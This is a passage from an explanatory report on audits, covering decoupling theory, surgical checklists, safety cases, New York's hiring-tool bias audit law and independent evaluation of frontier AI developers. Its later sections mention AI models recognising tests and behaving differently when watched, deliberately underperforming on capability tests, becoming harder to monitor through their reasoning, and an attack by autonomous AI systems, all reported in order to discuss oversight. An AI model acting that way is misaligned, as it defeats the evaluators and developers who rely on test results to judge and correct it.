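A company can also pass a precise and competent audit and carry on much as before. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered an explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because outsiders expect them to. Conforming brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the procedures improve the work. But the procedures often fit the work badly. An organisation would lose support if it dropped them and get in the way of its own work if it followed them closely, so it keeps them formally but works differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*.

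Meyer and Rowan observed that an organisation whose formal rules are decoupled from its daily work tends to avoid measuring its results. Hospitals count the patients they treat rather than those they cure, and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspections become ceremonial, because a thorough inspection would document the gap between the rules and the work. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff often believe in the organisation and work hard behind the scenes to keep it running.

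The theory also predicts that decoupling should be worst where output is hard to judge, as in education, because producers there depend more on looking right. Customers can easily judge a car, so a carmaker has to make a good one. By this reasoning, a rule about the miss rate for pneumonia should be harder to satisfy with ceremony than a rule about "responsible AI governance". The 1977 paper offers illustrations rather than measurements, so it explains how decoupling could happen but doesn't show how common it is.

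Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, applied this idea to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had by then multiplied in Britain and North America, and covered medicine, teaching and the environment as well as company accounts. Inspecting work directly is slow and needs specialists, so auditors tend to check the organisation's internal controls instead, and organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. The audit then reassures outsiders, which is why the book's subtitle calls audits "rituals of verification", and a scandal usually leads to demands for more auditing rather than doubts about it. Power also saw a danger opposite to decoupling, that audits may reshape the work itself, so that a teacher, for example, spends the day on whatever the inspectors count.

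In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) held that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may add to them.

Economists would expect similar behaviour from a company that only weighs costs. In the theoretical model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), an AI vendor chooses how much evidence to give outsiders and, separately, how much to spend on preventing harm. Buyers require a minimum amount of evidence, and the vendor supplies no more than that because extra evidence would cost money and make penalties more likely. It then prevents only as much harm as the expected penalties make worthwhile. Buyers can monitor the vendor after the purchase, but they do so less when switching vendors is expensive, because they can't do much about what they find.

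In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it to 37%. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27%, and adding strong independent audits eliminates it. The numbers are invented, and the last result follows almost directly from the assumed strength of the audits. The example is useful for showing how switching costs and audits affect what a vendor does to prevent harm. The vendor in the model already meets every formal requirement, so raising the paperwork standard alone would be an indirect way to make its product safer.

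### What happened when surgeons used a checklist

Checklists are popular because they remind busy people of steps they would otherwise forget, let a buyer compare two products on the same points, and cost far less than a fresh investigation of each product. Surgery is a good place to study their effects because hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone completes a checklist.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported on eight hospitals in eight countries, with 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist.

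Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it, at 101 hospitals. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Yet almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety specialist at Harvard, doubted those figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, and a ticked box may not show that anyone did the check.

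Allowing for chance, Ontario's data fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may still have reduced deaths. The data do rule out a fall of nearly half, which is what the first study found. Poor training seems an unlikely explanation for the difference, because 97 of the 101 hospitals had run some kind of special programme to introduce the checklist.

Later evidence is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% while the death rate stayed at about 1%. The most encouraging result, described in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, is from a 2019 Scottish study by Ramsay and colleagues, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths. Patients who did not have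 surgery showed no such improvement, so better hospital care in general is an unlikely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may have contributed to the fall.

The surgical checklist probably works when a team actually carries out the checks. It also has an advantage over most audit checklists, because counting instruments directly protects the patient, while confirming that a company has a testing policy does not directly protect anyone. Even so, a regulator in Ontario who looked only at compliance figures would have thought the checklist a near-perfect success. Urbach and colleagues could see otherwise because they also had death records.

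### Safety cases

The main alternative to a checklist is a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants. They extended the requirement to offshore oil after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988, and some AI researchers now propose safety cases for advanced models. The company has to explain why its evidence is good enough, rather than show that it has completed a list of steps someone else thought of, and a reviewer looks for flaws in the explanation.

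Suppose the X-ray company makes this case to the hospital, which will not accept more than 5% of pneumonias missed in any age group:

- *Claim:* the software is safe enough to flag pneumonia in adults at this hospital, where a doctor also reads every scan.
- *Argument:* the software misses 11% of cases in patients over 80, but the doctors catch 80% of those.
- *Evidence:* test results for each age group, and a study of how well the doctors read scans.

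Out of 1,000 patients over 80 with pneumonia, the software would miss 110, and the doctors would catch 88 of them. That leaves 22 missed cases, or 2.2%, which is well within the limit.

A good reviewer would ask where the 80% came from. If the doctors in the study read ordinary scans without the software, the figure is too optimistic. The software probably misses the faintest cases, which doctors also find hard, and a doctor who has just seen "no pneumonia" on the screen may look less carefully. If the doctors catch only half of the 110, the hospital misses 55 patients, or 5.5%, and the argument fails. The company needs a trial in which doctors see the software's answer while reading scans it got wrong. The standard did not prevent New York's DNA laboratory from making the same kind of claim about its analysts without running the equivalent test.

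The company could instead narrow the claim to patients under 80. The reviewer would then want to know whether the software rejects scans from older patients, since a warning in the manual may not stop anybody from submitting them.

Safety cases take time and expertise. Each one is different, so a buyer will struggle to compare two of them, and a small hospital may have nobody who can find the flaw in an argument about chest X-rays. The company also writes its own safety case and naturally looks for evidence that supports it. A hazard that nobody thinks of will be missing from a safety case, just as it would be from a checklist. Some advanced AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, which weakens any argument based on test results. A sensible reviewer would probably use a checklist for the known hazards and a safety case for whatever is specific to the system.

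A safety case can become paperwork too. In September 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had already assumed the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as box-ticking. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, a defence company the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported the safety case without having read the reports.

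## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software, but employers published few audit reports, and nobody could tell how many more they should have published. The city became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms in July 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the law's effects. The EU's rules for high-risk AI do not apply yet, so the New York law provides a rare record of how compulsory AI audits work in practice.

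### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, delayed the start twice and issued final rules in April 2023. The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an *automated employment decision tool* to screen candidates or choose staff for promotion in New York City. It also covers remote jobs in which the worker reports mainly to an office there.

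Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the department's narrow definition of that phrase, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion supported by other factors.

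An employer that uses a tool covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

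Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500.

These duties fall on the employer, although most employers rent their tools from a software vendor. The city can regulate businesses within its borders but not a developer based elsewhere. The employer therefore pays to audit software it did not build. Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data or how the tool works internally.

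### The impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the *impact ratio*. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job and the tool selects 200 of the men and 150 of the women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75.

US regulators have long used the *four-fifths rule* as a rule of thumb. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring practice may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look, though it does not prove discrimination. The example tool's ratio is 0.75, but Local Law 144 lets the employer publish that figure and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio. Other discrimination laws still apply. The City of New York (2025) lists among Local Law 144's limitations that it does not require employers to act when an audit finds bias.

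A useless hiring tool can also easily get a good ratio in an audit. If the software picked 20% of 1,000 men and 1,000 women by lottery, it would select about 200 of each, and the ratio would usually be above 0.9. With more applicants, it would usually be even closer to 1.0.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued before the law took effect that this measure cannot reliably detect bias, because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but men take all of the top 100 places. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, yet an employer that interviews only the top 100 will interview no women. Filippi and colleagues worked at Holistic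 AI, which later carried out audits under the law.

Combining data from different jobs can also hide bias. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 200 men and 100 women for the first, and 100 men and 200 women for the second. The ratio for each job is 0.5, but the combined ratio is 1.0 because the tool selected 300 men and 300 women overall. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not address the difference between the separate and combined ratios. The guidance also describes a vendor giving its auditor data pooled from several employers, which makes the problem more likely.

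The rules direct auditors to use historical data from real hiring but, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, since ratios for very small groups vary widely by chance. The published audits omitted a fifth of their impact ratios for this reason, and most of the missing figures concerned indigenous people. The audits do not cover age or disability.

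Some critics had predicted this. In Fortune in 2021, Alexandra Givens, president of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, approved of auditing for bias but called the city's standard weak and vague. She warned that the audits could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents that the law requires. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

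Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, of which 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The study does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided that the law does not cover the one they use. Employers may also have sent their notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications.

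The rules make it easy for an employer to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Two companies could rent the same software, which scores each applicant out of 100. If one counts the score more than any other factor, it needs an audit. If the other says it weighs the score and the interview equally, it doesn't. An applicant rejected by both has no way to check how either used the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

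Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*, meaning that outsiders find no evidence that a company has complied but cannot tell whether it had to. They could count employers that complied but not employers that broke the law. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so compliance rates may differ for shop or warehouse work, and some employers may have posted reports since. The main finding follows from how the rules define a tool, so neither limitation affects it.

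The reports were also hard to find and use. Students who failed to find a report had clicked through 17 or more pages on average. Employers put the reports in website footers, in careers FAQs and among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. None of the reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply, and the law does not even require employers to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disparity. An applicant who understood the ratio would still not know whether the company's human recruiters were fairer than the tool.

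### The audits that nobody posted

The reports that did appear were favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the four-fifths line. Hiring tools might be that fair, vendors might have adjusted them to clear the line, or employers with poor results might have kept those results private.

Auditors' accounts support the third explanation. For a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who carry out these audits. Wright and colleagues report that, according to the interviewees, many and perhaps most of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Auditors may exaggerate how many tools are bad, since they sell the remedy, but they have little reason to invent clients who break the law. In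 one documented case that also fits, an employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, then removed it before the students began their search. The employer did not reply when the researchers asked about it, and may have stopped using the tool.

An employer might well prefer to break the posting rule and risk the city's fines. A published ratio of 0.75 could become evidence in a discrimination case, because it uses the same formula that a federal investigator would use. Wright and colleagues argue that discrimination cases can cost much more than the city's maximum of $547,500 a year. Their example doesn't show this, because the company, whose software automatically rejected older applicants, settled with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) for $365,000. But their conclusion holds as long as the city rarely imposes fines, because even a small chance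 of an expensive lawsuit would then be the greater risk.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

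The department mostly waited for complaints, and it received two in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line, to report problems with hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The fullest account of the report is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits. They describe a call in which the operator told the caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. The online instructions did not explain how to file a complaint about a hiring tool, and the city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about one.

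The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or sought the help available from the city's technology office.

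Nobody has proved these 17 possible violations in a hearing. But the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so they had made some effort to comply. The comparison does not cover employers that posted no audit.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it could investigate on its own initiative and rarely did. If the Comptroller is right, the weak enforcement was partly the department's choice.

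In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), who then led the department, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga also said that it had received few complaints and would keep to an "education-first approach".

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. A low number of complaints is poor evidence that violations are rare when most callers cannot get through and applicants cannot tell which employers the law covers. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better reviews of bias audits and more use of the technology office. As Timko and Schmidt report, it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a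 process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the possible violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become much more aggressive, mostly in enforcing other laws. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the FTC, took over under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026), given to the council in May 2026, lists many recent cases, including $5 million obtained from three delivery apps over minimum pay and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules. None of the listed cases involved Local Law 144. The list was a selection of successes, so it does not prove that the city has fined nobody over a hiring tool, but a new commissioner would have had good reason to mention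 the first big penalty under a well-known law.

A lack of money is a weaker excuse for limited enforcement than it was. The budget that Levine presented raised the department's authorised staff to 561, its highest ever, although only 409 posts were filled. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, describes a new research and analytics division and lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. It advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In January, DLA Piper had also predicted stricter enforcement, though both are law firms, which benefit when clients worry about enforcement.

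The AI rule that the department proposed in October concerns customer-service chatbots. Companies would have to disclose them and let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). On hiring, the council has so far ordered more research through *Local Law 25 of 2026* (New York City Council, 2026), which requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those for hiring, affect employees. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an office inside the department to receive complaints about AI. The office could recommend enforcement but not impose penalties.

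### Where the law failed, and the case for it

Of the five conditions for an audit to hold a company accountable for a faulty system, the third was best met. If the interviews are reliable, auditors told their clients about poor ratios. The information went no further. Gender Shades published its results and named the companies, but in New York the employer controlled the report and had a reason to hide it.

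That fails the fourth condition, and the division of powers between agencies made the problem worse. The EEOC can act against discrimination, but it would not normally see an unpublished audit unless someone complained. The city can fine a company for not publishing its audit, but this law does not let it punish a bad ratio such as 0.75. So the fifth condition would have been hard to meet even if every employer had posted its report.

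The standard was weak because a tool that picks applicants at random can pass it, and data pooled across jobs can hide bias within each one. Auditors could see past hiring results but seldom the vendor's system, so measuring a disparity was easier than explaining it.

A defender of the law can fairly reply that discrimination was already illegal and that the city only wanted to make information public. Before the law, applicants and researchers had almost no impact ratios for commercial hiring tools. They now have several hundred, although these are probably the favorable ones. The law also gave auditors work and a chance to try out methods. A published ratio may help an applicant who sues, as applicants have sued Workday, a maker of hiring software.

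Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by changing what happens inside companies. An employer that has to consider an audit must find out what its software does, measure the results and decide whether it needs the tool. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but kept them elsewhere. Whether this helps or harms applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the software are less biased. Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination, because nobody knows which employers use the tools.

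Several of the faults look fixable. Wright and colleagues propose that the city collect all reports in one public place and one format, and that it set a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. With a minimum of 0.8, the employer in the example would have to change its tool or stop using it. This would give the fifth condition some force, although a lottery would still pass.

They also discuss a *safe harbour*, which would protect employers from liability for what they publish. This would encourage honest reporting, but it would remove the main legal consequence of a bad result. A minimum ratio would give employers a stronger reason to claim that their tools are not covered. They therefore consider it most important to widen the law's scope to include any software that reduces an applicant's data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. The two companies that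 rented the same software would then both need an audit, and a missing report would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

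## What auditors must be able to see and test

New York's auditors could seldom look inside the hiring tools they tested. This problem is harder with *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because many of their safety claims are about what happened inside the company. Suppose a developer states, "We tested this model for dangerous biological capability before internal use." A model with that capability could help someone make a biological weapon, and the timing of the test matters because staff often work with a new model long before the public can. An outsider who tests the finished model may still not know whether the company tested it before staff began using it.

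### From queries to staff interviews

An auditor with *query access* sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs, as a customer would. This was enough for Gender Shades, which measured only how often the products misclassified faces. Queries can also prove that a chatbot gives dangerous biological advice, since one bad answer is proof. But they can't prove that it never will, because the auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible questions. A refusal may also come from a filter around the model, in which case the auditor learns little about the model itself.

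*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued early on that auditors who can only query a model and see its outputs can miss failures, reach misleading conclusions and struggle to explain what they find. It said auditors should also have "white-box" access to the model's inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to the company's code, data, documentation and own test results.

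The most important inner workings are the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. An auditor who can alter them can retrain the model slightly so that it stops refusing, and then measure how well it answers biology questions. This tests the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability far better than questioning a model that still refuses. Auditors also learn a good deal from the raw *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which customers often see only in summary. Auditors cannot establish from the weights or the reasoning what the company did with the model, or when.

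Auditors need training data and logs to check a company's tests. The data can reveal that the model trained on the test questions, which would make its score meaningless. The logs carry dates, so an auditor can compare the day of a biology test with the day staff first used the model. They may also identify which *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved during training) the company tested. A test of a March checkpoint is weak evidence about a model that continued training until June. But an auditor cannot tell from a log whether somebody left entries out, or why a manager went ahead after a worrying result.

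Staff can sometimes answer those questions. An engineer might mention a team that had the model weeks before its official internal launch, which would give the auditor a reason to recheck the logs. Auditors also need to check what people report about their own work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a report in which the developer Anthropic drew partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

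Access has grown a great deal since 2024, at least for a few evaluators. METR (2025) read unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence, in writing and in conversation, for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Evaluators have also begun to attack the companies' internal defences. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which testers tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company and found new vulnerabilities at both. A customer could not have run either test, because the monitors cover only the company's own agents.

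These are exceptions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. When a developer shares more, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same model can justify very different amounts of confidence, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell them apart. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

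| Level | Basis of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, with conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and attention to risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
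| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The audit level would affect how well an auditor could check the developer's claim about its biology test. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might read the company's test report and repeat some of the tests. The auditor could then say with some confidence how the model performs on those tests, but would probably have to take the company's word for the dates.

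An AAL-2 auditor would compare the report with the logs, interview the people who ran the test and find out who approved internal use. This should expose honest mistakes and wording chosen to favor the company. For example, the company might date "internal use" from the day all its staff got the model, even though one research team had already been using it for six weeks. A company that had doctored its logs and coached its staff might still deceive the auditor.

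At AAL-3 the auditor would take less of this evidence on trust, for example by checking the logs against records from other systems. At AAL-4 the auditor would have to show that the company could not have faked the evidence to any significant degree. That might require records that nobody at the company can alter, covering every computer that could have run the model. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet, and they want companies and funders to pay for research and trials.

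AAL-2 would be enough for many purposes. A hospital or an insurer mostly needs protection against carelessness and exaggeration, which are probably more common than elaborate fraud. A government relying on a rival country's developer to keep an agreement would want a higher assurance level.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge a company as a whole, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and all three organizations evaluate frontier models and would gain work from such a scheme. The scale is still useful for describing the audits that companies already advertise, and the contributors' interest doesn't make it wrong.

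### How long a result lasts

Suppose an auditor confirms that the company ran a proper biology test in March and that the model scored poorly, which was reassuring. In April the company connects the model to a search tool and a library of laboratory protocols. In May it loosens a filter that had annoyed legitimate scientists. The March result, though still accurate, now describes a system the company no longer runs.

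The tools around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has pointed out that a weaker model may outperform a stronger one if it has better software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An auditor who tests only the model can miss the effect of that software.

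Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would check slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, review the system again after a new release or serious incident, and use software to monitor continuously for smaller changes. The annual visit that ISO/IEC 42001 requires covers only the periodic checks.

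Even a close, well-informed review can be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier.

### Models that recognise tests

Advanced models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. A model that refuses to help with a weapon during a test might therefore help during ordinary use, just as a driver who slows down for a speed camera might speed elsewhere. A model might also do badly on a capability test on purpose, leading the auditor to underestimate what it can do.

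More test questions won't solve this if the model recognises them all. An auditor can read the raw chain of thought for signs that the model suspects a test, or study records of what it did in real work. Both require the company's cooperation. Reading the chain of thought may also be getting less reliable. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI safety researchers, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, a chain of thought that never mentions a test is only weak evidence that the model did not notice one.

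Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for moving evaluators inside the companies. One is evaluation awareness. The others are that severe harm may occur during internal use, long before release, and that safety depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. The article appeared in September, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught that problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

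### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. The arrangements that followed differ considerably.

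Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR staff had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes reports that there are six of them and that Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and narrower rights to publish.

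OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail.

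| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models with raw reasoning, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
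| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | Yes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say in conversation | Yes, except results about models that only OpenAI uses |

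OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR published its first large assessment at Anthropic a week after its staff finished their work there.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and internal use was one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that OpenAI had used a dangerous model for months without testing it, the public might not learn of it unless OpenAI released the model. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it can ask for more during the pilot and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

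Critics say OpenAI is falling short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow. She says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

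### What METR found and could publish

METR's assessment at Anthropic is the best early test of what closer access achieves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They took no payment, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not surprise them.

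Anthropic's private records gave METR a different picture from the public report. The public risk report in August said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would have given readers the wrong impression. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it also thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

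*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In its pilot at four companies earlier that year, METR saw less, and it reported that no redactions beyond those noted in the text had mattered to its conclusions. Closer access may well lead to heavier redaction, because the most revealing records are also the ones a company most wants to keep from its rivals.

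METR could at least say that the evidence existed and list the important items it had to leave out. Its conclusion is valuable to readers who trust METR, but anyone who doubts METR has little evidence to judge it by. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic in May and again in November, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could presumably end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

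### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) attributes the dismissals to alleged mishandling of confidential information.

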